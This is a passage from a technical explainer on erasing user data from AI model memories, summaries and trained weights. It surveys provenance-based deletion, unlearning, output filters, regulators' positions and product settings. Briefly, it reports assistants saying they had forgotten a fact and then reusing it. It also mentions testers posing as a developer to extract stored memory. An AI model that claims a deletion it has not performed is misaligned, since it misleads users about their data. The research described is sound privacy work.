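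An assistant could use the same labels. If the link from a chat to a memory is deep, deleting the chat "Packing list" also deletes the memory of the move. The link from a memory to the user's account should be shallow, because deleting one memory shouldn't close the account. With a refcount link, a memory based on several chats would keep what the deleted chat had contributed, so the assistant would need to rewrite the memory.

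Developers often forgot about deletion when nothing reminded them. Between April and July 2019, Instagram's developers could add some types of link without a label. They created 70 of these and handled deletion for only 14. At Facebook, where labels were compulsory, an expert review found that developers had chosen the correct label 97.6% of the time. Facebook was adding links so quickly that this still meant about two wrong labels a day.

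DELF therefore checks the labels. During development, it rejects any type of data that no deletion could reach. Of 151 new types in one sample, 62.2% failed this check at some point, and developers corrected them before release. Once a feature is in use, DELF compares the labels with patterns in the data. If a link and the item it points to always appear at the same time, they probably belong together and the label should be deep. If many items link to the same target, the label should probably be shallow. In a test on 4,000 types of link, these and similar rules found the right label for about three quarters, and 95% of their suggestions were correct.

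Between May 2018 and April 2019, DELF found 3,266 cases in which developers had failed to handle deletion. In one, Facebook's dating service had reused the mailbox from ordinary Facebook accounts, but the old deletion code didn't cover dating accounts. The service would have kept people's private messages after they deleted their accounts, but DELF detected the mistake during internal testing. An AI company could make the same mistake if it added a shopping feature that reused its assistant's memory store.

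Deleting everything linked to an item can take a while, so DELF removes the item itself immediately. This hides the linked data, because Facebook's products have to check that the item still exists before they show anything that belongs to it. DELF then deletes the rest in the background, retrying failed steps and alerting engineers if a deletion stops making progress. Of about 12 billion deletions that finished on 31 July 2019, 86% took 45 seconds or less, and 99.99999% took no more than 90 days. The slowest deletion, of a single photo, took more than 90 days because the system dropped some of the work and the servers were overloaded.

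A wrong label can also delete too much. In October 2019, developers reused a deep link for photo sharing on Instagram. People who shared someone else's photo could then delete the original by deleting their own post. About 17,000 photos were lost this way, and Facebook later restored them from its logs. An assistant that deletes many linked items at once needs a similar way to recover from mistakes, at least for users who haven't chosen deletion without undo.

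These results come from Facebook's own staff and concern a social network. DELF follows only the links that developers have declared, so it could find a memory linked to a chat, but not a later reply that reveals the user's city and has no link to the original message.

### Tracing what the assistant wrote

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) tested this problem on three commercial assistants in August 2026. In a chat with Gemini, a user mentioned living in Paris, then asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. The user deleted the messages that named Paris and the replies to them, then asked for help with a job application that required a preferred city. Gemini chose Paris. The remaining messages didn't name the city, but they mentioned the Seine and the Louvre.

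Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it wouldn't keep the fact, but later used it again from the chat history. After being asked to forget a fact, ChatGPT repeated it in the next exchange. These single demonstrations show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Ohrimenko proposes deleting every reply that could contain the information. To do so, the software has to know each reply's context, which is everything the model received when it wrote the reply. A reply depends on every message in its context and on everything those messages depended on. For a message *m*, the full set to delete is:

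Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m′*) for every reply *m′* that had *m* in its context

A correct deletion removes everything in this set and keeps the rest of the chat.

The paper's main example is a chat of eight messages. In message 1, the user mentions living in Paris.

| Message | Written by | Context | After deleting message 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | – | Removed |
| 2 | Assistant | 1 | Removed |
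| 3 | User | – | Kept |
| 4 | Assistant | 1, 3 | Removed |
| 5 | User | – | Kept |
| 6 | Assistant | 5 | Kept |
| 7 | User | – | Kept |
| 8 | Assistant | 1, 7 | Removed |

Message 1 was context for 2, 4 and 8, so deleting it also removes those three and keeps 3, 5, 6 and 7. Deleting only the messages that match "I live in Paris" would remove 1 and 2 but leave 4 and 8, which also reveal the location.

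Ohrimenko built DeLLM, a system that applies this rule. It stores the chat's provenance, a record of which source records each piece of derived data came from. The provenance is a graph in which each message is a point and arrows run to each reply from the messages in its context. To delete message 1, DeLLM starts there and follows the arrows until they run out.

Information from messages the model no longer receives can also reach it through later messages. In a second example, the model gets only the last five messages each time. When it writes message 8, it no longer gets message 1, but it still gets message 4, which it wrote using message 1 and which conveys the location.

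The rule is strict because a reply counts as dependent on a message even if the message did not affect it. If the model received the whole chat every time, deleting message 1 would remove all four replies, including the unrelated message 6. To limit these deletions, DeLLM gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the current question, but users can still lose replies they wanted to keep.

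Memory summaries make this harder, since one summary may depend on hundreds of messages. Ohrimenko suggests including the summaries in the graph. When a user deletes one of the source messages, the system can rewrite the summary from the rest.

### How well DeLLM worked

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with two small OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5-nano. In the persona test, each of 100 invented people shared ten facts with the assistant and then asked it to delete one. The author test used longer facts about invented writers, with 40 to delete and 400 to keep. Another language model graded the answers.

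The table shows how often the models correctly answered questions about the deleted facts, before and after deletion. The last column gives the score of a model with no memory, which had to guess.

| Test | Model | Asked to forget | DeLLM | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | gpt-4.1-nano | 100% → 96% | 100% → 2.5% | 1% |
| Personas | gpt-5-nano | 100% → 98.5% | 100% → 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Authors | gpt-4.1-nano | 75% → 70% | 95% → 27.5% | 32.5% |
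| Authors | gpt-5-nano | 89% → 95% | 92.5% → 37.5% | 35% |

Asking the model to forget had little effect, but DeLLM brought accuracy to 27.5% and 37.5%, close to guessing (last column). Ohrimenko found no trace of the answers in DeLLM's storage.

In one case, accuracy rose from 89% to 95% after the model was asked to forget. Ohrimenko suggests the request may have helped, because it repeated the fact shortly before the question. DeLLM avoids this by leaving deletion requests out of its message store.

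After the deletion in the persona test, both models still correctly answered every question about the facts DeLLM was supposed to keep. But giving the models fewer messages lowered their accuracy in a third test, which used conversations written by people. With DeLLM, gpt-4.1-nano answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 84% when it had the whole conversation. For gpt-5-nano, the figures were 69% and 76%.

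A simpler method would be to delete every message that resembles the request. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 of the personas, using the similarity between embeddings. The threshold sets how similar a message has to be before the system deletes it, so a lower threshold deletes more. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards.)

A threshold of 0.8 missed traces of the deleted facts, and the model could still answer about 80% of the questions about them. At 0.2, this fell to 9%, but unrelated messages were also removed, and accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep dropped from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a threshold of 0.1, which reduced accuracy on the retained facts to 25.8%. A builder also can't reuse one threshold everywhere, because its effect depends on the data. On the conversations written by people, a threshold of 0.8 left about 40% of the answers recoverable,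 half as many as in the persona test.

The tests were easier than real use in some respects. Each request identified the exact message to delete, whereas a person might type "forget where I live". The facts were also short and invented. Larger models might be better at working out a deleted fact from what remains.

DeLLM also doesn't track links between the user's own messages. If someone writes "I live in Paris" and later mentions running beside the Seine, the second message has no arrow from the first because the assistant didn't write it, so deleting the first leaves the second in place. In the eight-message example, the user's questions in messages 3 and 7 stay for the same reason, even if their wording hints at the city.

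Ohrimenko's definition allows a system to mark messages as unavailable to the model without removing them from storage. Marking them is enough to stop the assistant from using them, but a company that promises erasure would also have to delete the stored messages.

### What survives in summaries

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what different deletion methods leave behind. They hid invented codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in long chat histories and had the system summarise each session. After deleting a code, they tried to get the assistant to reveal it by asking for it directly, asking what the assistant remembered about the user, and posing as a developer who wanted to see its memory. The table shows results for Google's Gemma 3 12B model when the summaries listed key personal facts.

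| Deletion method | Original message | Summary | Codes still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | Unchanged | 21% |
| Original only | Code removed | Unchanged | 21% |
| Rewrite summaries | Code removed | Written again from the cleaned messages | 0% |
| Full purge | Code removed | Code removed, and empty entries dropped | 0% |
| Redaction | Code replaced with "[REDACTED]" | Code replaced with "[REDACTED]" | 0% |

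Deleting only the original left 21% of the codes recoverable, the same as with no deletion. Most codes were unrecoverable because the summaries had never included them. The result was similar for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with 22% recoverable after deleting only the original. All three methods that also changed the summaries reduced this to zero.

A builder can therefore choose between these methods for other reasons. Rewriting the summary gives the most natural text but requires another run of the model. Redaction takes less computation, but a reader who sees "The user moved to [REDACTED] for a new job" can tell that something is missing and roughly what it was.

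The deletion tests used only 50 chat histories, and the researchers counted a code as recovered only if the assistant repeated it exactly. Exact matching suits random codes, but personal facts can survive in other words. For example, a summary with "Paris" removed might still describe the user as settling into the French capital. The researchers also didn't test whether information survived in embeddings or caches.

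Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, found much more residue. After they deleted the original message, a single question recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in about two thirds of cases, while matched systems that had never received the secret revealed nothing. The summaries in this test copied the messages word for word, so every secret remained in them after the deletion. The difference between 21% and two thirds probably comes more from how the systems wrote their summaries than from how they deleted data.

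In another experiment, the researchers split a secret code into three labelled parts and stored them in separate records, with a public rule for joining them. No record contained the whole code, so a search for the exact code would have found nothing to delete, but three models reassembled it in 62% to 99% of cases.

Saleh and colleagues recorded which messages each summary drew on, then used that record to delete or rebuild every summary that drew on the deleted message. Afterward, the models recovered none of the secrets. The researchers had designed this record to be complete, but a real product's record may have gaps. They also tested a filter that blocked new copies of the secret from entering memory. It erased nothing already stored, so it can only supplement a deletion.

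### Secrets that scattered clues reveal

Some information survives even if the system removes the original message and everything derived from it. The Paris user may have asked about French tax forms, a broken boiler in the 11th arrondissement and the fastest way to the Gare du Nord. These questions were not derived from the message about the move, but together they make the city obvious.

*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a test for such cases, with 456 invented secrets in 15 long conversations, each covering one to three months of work, family and social life. One message states each secret outright, and about eight others give clues to it, usually spread over eight separate sessions. No single clue reveals the secret on its own.

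In one case, the user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer (CFO). Someone could work this out from four facts: the company hired the firm, a certain woman owns it, she is married to a certain man, and he is the CFO. Two messages support each fact, so 16 combinations of messages (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) reveal the secret. But deleting both messages for any one fact leaves none of those combinations complete.

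The researchers measured native recovery, in which the assistant searched its own memory for an answer, and residual recovery, in which the same model received all the surviving clues directly. The assistant could choose one of four answers or decline to answer. The model the researchers used to check the questions never got one right without access to the memory.

The table gives the results for the simplest memory design, which stores every message word for word and writes no summaries. The ranges cover four language models.

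| Stage | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the message that states the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| After deleting ten more messages chosen by a language model | 8–11% | 41–46% |

After the second stage, the same model could still infer more than 40% of the secrets from what remained in the assistant's memory, even though the assistant would appear to have lost most of them. Across all five memory designs, the share of secrets that could still be recovered was 85–99% after the first stage and 39–76% after the second.

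Ten deletions should have been enough, because removing any one secret required deleting only two to five well-chosen messages. The cleanup failed mainly because it considered only the 20 messages most similar to the deletion request, and these contained only about half the clues. A message can supply a necessary clue without sharing any words with the request. Deleting all 20 still left 43–51% of the secrets recoverable in two of the designs and 66–72% in a third. Considering 60 messages and deleting only ten worked better than deleting all of the original 20.

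In the CFO case, the first 20 messages included only two of the clues, each about a different fact. The model deleted both, but the second message for each fact remained, so the secret could still be recovered. With 30 messages, the model could have deleted both clues about the hiring, but it left one. With 50, it deleted both clues about the marriage, and the secret was no longer recoverable. The researchers point out that every clue in this case mentioned a person or firm directly connected to those in the request. A search that followed names could have found enough of the clues sooner.

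Provenance alone wouldn't solve this problem. Most of the clues came before the message that stated the secret, so they can't have been derived from it. They are ordinary records that the user may need, such as a contract or a dinner booking, so deleting them automatically would be hard to justify. But a system could search for them and let the user decide which to delete.

The researchers designed these secrets to leave several trails, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in real chats. Residual recovery also assumes that someone can find all the surviving clues among thousands of messages. That would be hard for a partner snooping for ten minutes, but easier for an assistant whose search improves with the next update. A company can promise to delete a message and what the assistant made from it, but it shouldn't promise that nobody could ever work out the fact.

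### A procedure for deleting one fact

The order of the steps matters because a system that deletes a message too early may no longer be able to find what came from it. The sequence below combines the methods above for the Paris user.

1. **Match the request.** A delete button identifies the exact item. For a typed request, search by wording, by name and by meaning. Keep the request itself out of memory and search.

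2. **Trace what came from each match.** Follow the provenance graph to replies, saved memories, summaries and embeddings, and save a list of their item numbers. If older data has no provenance, plan to rebuild every summary that could have drawn on it.

3. **Look for clues.** Search for related names and places, such as the new employer or the Gare du Nord. Keep these results separate, because the user may want to keep most of them.

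4. **Show the user what will go.** Ohrimenko recommends listing all the affected messages with an explanation for each. Labels such as "matches your request", "written using this message" and "may hint at this" would be enough. Tick the first two groups in advance and leave the third unticked. Let the user keep a reply they need, with a warning that it may still contain the fact.

5. **Stop using the data.** Hide every selected item at once, clear the caches and refresh any open chats. Cancel background jobs that have already read the items. Otherwise, a job that read the Paris message a minute ago could write the move into a new summary just after the user deletes it.

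6. **Rebuild mixed summaries.** Write them again from the remaining source records. Don't ask the model to edit the old version, because that would put the deleted fact back in front of it. Replace the embeddings of the old summaries too.

7. **Remove the hidden items from storage.** If the user chose the option with undo, wait until the seven days are over. Remove each item with its embedding, tags and links in a single operation where the database allows it, and retry any part that fails. Rebuild indexes that only mark embeddings as deleted.

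8. **Deal with logs and backups.** Destroy the relevant keys or let the copies expire by the promised date. Add the item numbers to a deletion list stored outside the backups, and apply the list before any restored system goes back into use.

9. **Check the result.** Search each store for the item numbers, then look for the fact in the rebuilt summaries. A reply from the assistant that it no longer remembers Paris isn't enough, given how often the models in *MEMCUT* failed to find clues that were still there.

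10. **Issue the receipt.** Send it once the live systems have reported success, without waiting for the backups to expire. Name the stores that the deletion covered. If the user decided to keep some of the possible clues, add that someone might still be able to infer the deleted fact from them.

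## When the data has already been used to train a model

The ten steps above remove the Paris fact from everything the assistant can look up. They don't change the weights of any model the company has already trained on the chat, so those weights may still contain some of it.

### How a chat gets into the weights

Training software gives a model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or part of a word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this across the whole training set. The finished model runs without the training set, so deleting a chat from the company's servers does not change the weights.

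What the weights retain depends on the text. Thousands of people have written something like "I have moved to Paris for a new job", so a model can learn to predict that sentence without a particular user's copy. But nothing else in the training set predicts the digits of that user's new phone number, so the model can predict them only by memorizing them. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare or unique text, repetition, larger models and longer prompts as factors that can increase memorization. A phone number can be both unique and repeated, for example if the user pasted it into a dozen letters to landlords.

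Researchers measure rarity by counting how many training examples contain a string. Under the definition used in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), a model has "k-eidetic" memorization of a string if someone can extract the string from the model and it appears in at most *k* training examples. Cases with *k* = 1 are the most worrying for privacy because the string came from a single document.

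Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested Pythia, a family of older open models, on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and network addresses from their training data. Given the right context, the largest model tested repeated 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest repeated 2.7%. Memorization also increased with the amount of training.

These models learned from web pages, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude would repeat something from a user's chat. Tests of this kind can also exaggerate the danger. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) re-examined strings that an earlier test had flagged as memorized. Most contained no sensitive personal information, and a model trained on different data could predict them too. But according to the paper, sensitive information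 is harder to predict than other text, so such tests are less likely to detect it.

### Retraining, in full or in part

The surest way to remove data from a trained model is to delete it from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. For a large language model this may take months, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies, so a company can't do it for every deleted message.

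A method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) reduces the retraining needed to delete data. The company divides its training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model after each one. When a user asks a question, software combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. To delete a message, the company retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last copy saved before the message was added.

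Suppose training on all the data takes 100 days of computing. With 20 equal shards, each shard takes five days. With ten slices per shard, each slice takes half a day. If the Paris message is in slice 7 of its shard, the company loads the copy saved after slice 6 and repeats slices 7 to 10 without the message:

4 slices × 0.5 days = 2 days, instead of 100

Retraining to remove a message in a random position takes 2.75 days on average. But the advantage shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If the company waits until it has 100 requests, for messages spread at random, almost every shard will contain at least one of those messages, often in an early slice, and retraining would take about 85 days on average. A popular assistant could receive 100 deletion requests within seconds.

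SISA also has drawbacks when nobody deletes anything. Each model in this example learns from only a twentieth of the data, which can make its answers less accurate, and the company has to store 200 saved copies. The company also can't apply the method to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way. SISA is therefore more practical for a small model trained on user data, such as a classifier that sorts support requests, than for the large model behind an assistant.

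### Approximate unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain training data had never been used. SISA does this exactly, by retraining. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, which is much cheaper. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) expresses the goal roughly as follows, where *θ* is the model's weights, *D* the full training set and *F* the part to forget:

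Unlearn(*θ*, *F*) ≈ Train(*D* without *F*)

In practice, the software searches for weights that make this total as small as possible:

forget loss on *F* + *λ* × retain loss on the rest of *D*

The forget loss typically falls as the model gets worse at reproducing *F*. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse at everything else. The number *λ* balances the two. If it is too low, the model may lose unrelated abilities, and if it is too high, the model may retain more of *F*.

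A model can score well on a forget loss based on its answers by no longer giving an answer that its weights still contain. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether this happens. They trained a model to memorize the year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number of 400 invented people. They then applied five approximate unlearning methods to some of the data and tried to recover it with full access to the model.

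After one of these methods, the model typically answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense, which suggested that the postcodes were gone, but the researchers still recovered up to 97% of them. They found similar problems with other methods and concluded that current unlearning often fails to remove private information. They think their results underestimate the risk because their recovery techniques were simple.

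This private data should have been relatively easy to delete, because nobody can work out one person's insurance number from another's. General knowledge is harder to delete because its facts are connected, so removing one can damage others. The study also shows that whether a deletion appears to have worked depends heavily on the test used. A technique that had recovered "forgotten" general knowledge in earlier research recovered little of this private data, so a company that relied on it alone could have declared the deletion a success.

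The 97% is the highest figure, not an average, and the researchers had deliberately made the model memorize the data. Recovery also required access to the model's internals, which someone chatting with an assistant doesn't have. Unlearning may still protect the data from a curious user, but it offers much less protection if the company publishes the weights or someone steals them. The company shouldn't describe unlearning as deletion.

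### Output filters and the next model

An output filter checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks or removes certain information, such as a particular phone number. A company can add one within hours. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so this is suppression.

A filter for a phone number is fairly simple, although it may miss a number written out in words. Names are harder to filter, because blocking "Marie Martin" would also block answers about every other Marie Martin, while a description of the same person without her name could get through. The company also has to keep a record of what to block, much as data brokers keep suppression lists. A filter works only in products that use it, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it.

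Developers and industry bodies have nevertheless argued for this approach in responses to a consultation by the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator. According to the ICO's summary, *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, they mainly argued that retraining to erase personal data would be impractical or technically infeasible, and that companies should handle erasure in the application, particularly with output filters. They have a financial interest in avoiding retraining, but they are right that it is expensive.

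The cheapest way to remove data from a model is to leave it out of the training set for the next version. Companies train new models anyway, so this adds little cost beyond checking the training set against a list of deletions. The old model keeps whatever it memorized until the company retires it, and the company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

A new model may still contain the memorized phone number if the company builds it by continuing to train the old model's weights. The number could also carry over if the company trains the new model on text that the old model wrote.

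### When regulators treat a model as personal data

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to its training set. In December 2024, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it. National regulators have to judge each model separately.

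A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data trained it, there is an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model or obtaining it through questions, even by accident. Regulators should consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A public model may need tougher tests than one that only employees can use. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks the test covered.

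The EDPB accepts that output controls can reduce the risk of a model revealing personal data in response to questions, but notes that they may not affect the risk of someone extracting the data directly from the model. A company that relies only on an output filter would therefore struggle to show that its model is anonymous.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase the affected data. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, when proportionate. The FTC has also required companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. These orders punish unlawful training but don't give someone who agreed to training a simple way to remove one chat from a model.

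The EDPB suggests extra safeguards for individuals that can go beyond the legal minimum. Companies could let people report when a model repeats their data, and could use techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training. Evidence from Hu and colleagues suggests that these attempts may not fully succeed.

The UK ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* warns that erasure may require retraining or deleting a model if the model contains training examples by design. One example is the support vector machine, an older type of classifier that keeps some of its training examples to sort new ones. A chatbot that repeats a phone number is better described as a model that leaks personal data by accident, and for such models the ICO concedes that erasure may be "difficult or impossible". Unless the person presents evidence that the model reveals their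 data, the company may not be able to tell whether the request has any basis.

The ICO is stricter about the training set. One person's data rarely matters to the purpose of training, so a company is unlikely to have a good reason to refuse to erase it from the set. Erasing the data doesn't oblige the company to delete models already trained on it, unless those models contain the data or someone could infer it from them.

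Both regulators returned to the subject in 2026. In July, the EDPB published a draft for consultation, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which would replace the 2014 EU guidance that the opinion had relied on. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that under the draft the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. For AI models, this could mean that a developer with the weights holds personal data while a customer who can only send questions does not.

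In October, the ICO announced that ten large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The commitments include better ways for people to exercise their rights. But the ICO accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model remains an open problem, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

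### Training settings in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Since nobody has a cheap and reliable way to remove data after training, the setting that keeps it out beforehand matters more than the delete button. The three assistants attach different conditions to it:

| Assistant | Setting that controls training | What comes with it | What happens when a user deletes a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (personal accounts) | "Improve the model for everyone" | It covers remembered information as well as chats | A saved memory made from the chat may remain |
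| Claude | A choice to allow training | Allowing it extends storage from 30 days to as long as five years | Anthropic leaves the chat out of future training |
| Gemini | Keep Activity | Turning it off also removes the chat history and access to several Google services | Google can keep human-reviewed copies for up to three years |

While the ChatGPT setting is on, OpenAI may train on both chats and remembered information, which users could easily miss. If the Paris user deletes "Packing list" but leaves the saved memory, a sentence about the move is still available for training. OpenAI excludes its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces from training by default, so the same person may have different protection at work and at home.

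Opting out of training, like deleting a chat, has no effect on models the company has already trained. OpenAI's help page on memory explains how to opt out, but doesn't mention models trained before the user did so.

Connected apps also affect people who never saw the setting. The person who sent the relocation email to the Paris user's Gmail account may not know that an assistant can read it. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission revealed in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their assistants could reach. The commission, which supervises many global technology companies on behalf of the EU, told them that such training would break the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The statement doesn't name the companies.

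### What an interface can promise at each stage

**Before training.** A company can make its strongest promise here, because it still controls every copy. If the user opts out or deletes the chat in time, the company can leave it out of training altogether. The EDPB suggests an unconditional opt-out from the start and a reasonable wait between collecting data and using it. The wait would give people a deadline they could act on. With an invented date, the notice could read:

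> We may use this chat to train our models, but not before 1 March 2027. If you delete it or turn off training by then, we won't use it.

The company then has to check its deletion list again just before training begins, since it may have assembled the training set weeks earlier.

**During the retention period.** After the user presses delete, copies may remain for 30 days, and a training set may contain one of them. The company can promise not to start any new training with the chat from that moment, even though it hasn't yet erased every copy. To keep this promise, it has to be able to find the chat in its training sets. Removing names and account numbers makes that harder, so the company may need to keep a separate, protected list that links each training example to its source record. If a training run has already started, the notice should mention it:

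> We have stopped using this chat and will erase our copies by 4 January 2027. A model we are training now may already have learned from it.

The company shouldn't say a chat has been "deleted", "forgotten" or "unlearned" by a model unless it has retrained the model without that chat. It can promise to leave the chat out of the training data for later models, and it can give people a way to report personal details that appear in answers. The company should investigate these reports itself, because ordinary users can't test what a model's weights contain.

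> We used this chat to train a model released in May 2026. Deleting the chat won't change that model, but we won't use it to train new ones. If the assistant reveals your personal details, you can report it here. We can block them in its answers, but the model may still contain them.

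## Keeping the system useful after a deletion

Deleting data can make an assistant worse at things the user still wants from it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), which introduces a test for memory systems, defines the task as removing what the user named "while preserving the rest of the memory". The Paris user could run into four problems:

- They ask for lunch near the office, and the assistant no longer knows which city to search.
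- The summary that mentioned Paris also recorded that they are vegetarian, and now both facts are gone.
- An older memory has survived, so the assistant thinks they live in Leeds but still expects their partner to join them in Paris.
- A week later, the assistant reads the relocation email in Gmail and saves the move again.

No delete button can prevent the lunch problem, because it follows from the user's request to forget the city. But deleting the city can also erase what the assistant knows about the user's diet, which they never asked it to forget. Losses of that kind can be the biggest drawback of a thorough deletion.

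### How one deletion spreads

Destroying a message's encryption key leaves any summary of the message readable. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) addresses this with Linera, a system that computes a derived memory's key from the keys of everything available to the model when it wrote that memory. To forget a message, Linera permanently removes its own ability to compute the message's key. It then can't compute the key of any memory derived from the message, directly or through other memories, so all of them become unreadable at once without the software having to find them.

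The researchers planted 35 invented secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a small language model write memories from them. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and searched for traces, with access to every file and all current keys. They recovered some information about all 35 secrets after an ordinary deletion, 22 when each message had its own key, and none with Linera.

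The price is that Linera, like DeLLM, treats everything the model saw as a source, even if the model ignored it. Suppose a summary draws on *k* messages and the user deletes a random fraction *p* of all their messages. Each message survives with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* survive with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that the deletion touches the summary is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

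If the user deletes 1% of their messages, a summary of 10 messages has a 10% chance of losing a source (1 − 0.99^10). For a summary of 100 messages, the chance is 63%.

In the main test, deleting 1% of messages made 74.8% of derived memories unreadable. The average memory drew on 167 messages, and the formula gives 81% for that number. The measured figure is lower partly because the number of sources varied widely, and memories with few sources usually survived. The average was so high because the model read three earlier memories whenever it summarised a new session, so the new memory also depended on their sources. Deleting a single message erased an average of 58 of the 967 memories written from five conversations.

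The formula assumes that people delete messages at random. Someone deleting mentions of their move to Paris would probably delete several messages from the same few chats, which should affect fewer summaries than deleting the same number scattered over a year. But a fact from an early chat may have been in the assistant's context when it wrote much of what came later.

The researchers also connected Linera to the memory software Mem0, which gives its model the last ten messages each time it extracts facts. In a run of 60 messages, erasing the secrets left only 3 of 130 memories readable.

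### Writing memories from less text

In the formula, a memory's fragility depends on how much the model reads when it writes the memory, so a one-line summary of 100 messages is as fragile as a long one. Ameur and colleagues therefore had the model extract facts from four messages at a time, without showing it any earlier memories. The table compares this method with session summaries, both tested with a larger model on all ten conversations in the collection. The answer score, out of 100, measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

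| How the model wrote memories | Memories lost after deleting 1% of messages | Score before deletion | Score after deletion | Score after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a whole session and earlier memories | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| From four messages at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

The researchers scored only questions whose evidence had survived, so the entire drop from 27.8 to 13.8 comes from losing information that nobody asked to delete.

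If the assistant writes its notes from four-message extracts, deleting the message about Paris would remove only the notes from that part of "Packing list", such as one saying that the user owns two suitcases. The note about their diet would remain because it came from another chat.

Small extracts require the model to run more often. In two of the conversations, 214 short runs replaced 38 long ones. The model may also miss patterns that appear only across several chats, although the scores don't show this. All the models were small by current standards. A stronger model might lose less detail when it summarises a whole session, which would shrink the advantage of short extracts.

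The larger model also copied more secrets word for word into derived memories when it used short extracts (68 of 71 planted secrets) than when it summarised whole sessions (60). A product that switches to short extracts but deletes only the original message could therefore leave more secrets in its derived memories.

Another way to lose fewer memories is to guess which sources the model actually used. When the researchers counted only the three most similar items as sources, deleting 1% of messages erased 19.4% of memories instead of 74.8%. But memories that the guess missed still contained the subject of 3 of the 35 secrets. The researchers advise companies that use this shortcut not to claim that they erase derived data.

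### Rebuilding from what survives

Rebuilding restored the answer scores almost completely in both rows of the table. The model rewrote the lost memories from the surviving messages and memories. For the Paris user, a new summary of "Packing list" would leave out the move but could still mention the suitcases.

After a 1% deletion, the model had to rewrite the memories of 169 of the 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one powerful graphics processor. With four-message extracts, it had to redo only 57 short pieces. Rebuilding takes little computing for one person's account, but the total is large for a service with many millions of users, so a company might collect deletion requests and rebuild the memories overnight. Until then, the assistant can't use the old summary and will know less about the user.

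A company can rebuild a summary only if it still has the sources. Claude's memories can outlast the chats they came from, for example when an organisation lets its chats expire. If the user then deletes one fact from a summary, the company may have nothing left to write a new summary from. It can avoid this by storing separate facts from the start, so that removing one doesn't require rewriting the others. This is better than keeping every chat forever, which would defeat the purpose of letting chats expire.

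A rebuild could also undo a correction the user made directly to the summary, such as changing "eats fish" to "vegetarian", so the system should store each correction as its own source record.

### Showing the user what else will go

A system that records provenance can work out the side effects of a deletion before carrying it out. The delete dialogue could include a preview like this one, with invented numbers:

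Before deleting a message, a system can show the user which other memories would be lost with it. For example, the deletion might affect 14 other memories, 11 of which the system can rebuild from the user's other chats. The system would then list the remaining three, "You are vegetarian", "You prefer short emails" and "Your partner arrives in June", and let the user tick any they want to keep.

If the user ticks the box to keep the diet, the system should save it as a new statement from the user, with that day's date and no link to the deleted message. Keeping the old memory would leave derived data whose source no longer exists. The system should warn the user that the partner's arrival hints at the move.

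Few people will check 60 items, so long previews have the same weakness as long lists of stored data. The dialogue could show only memories that the system can't rebuild, with recently used ones at the top.

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) warns that premature deletion can remove context needed for safe personalisation, and recommends making both retention and deletion "auditable and reversible where possible". Nobody can restore a memory once Linera has discarded the key to it, so a product with an undo period would have to keep the key until that period ends.

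### Asking again or using a default

After a user deletes their stored city, the assistant can ask for it when an answer depends on it. "Which city should I look in?" is a good way to ask, whereas "Are you still in Paris?" would show that the deletion had failed.

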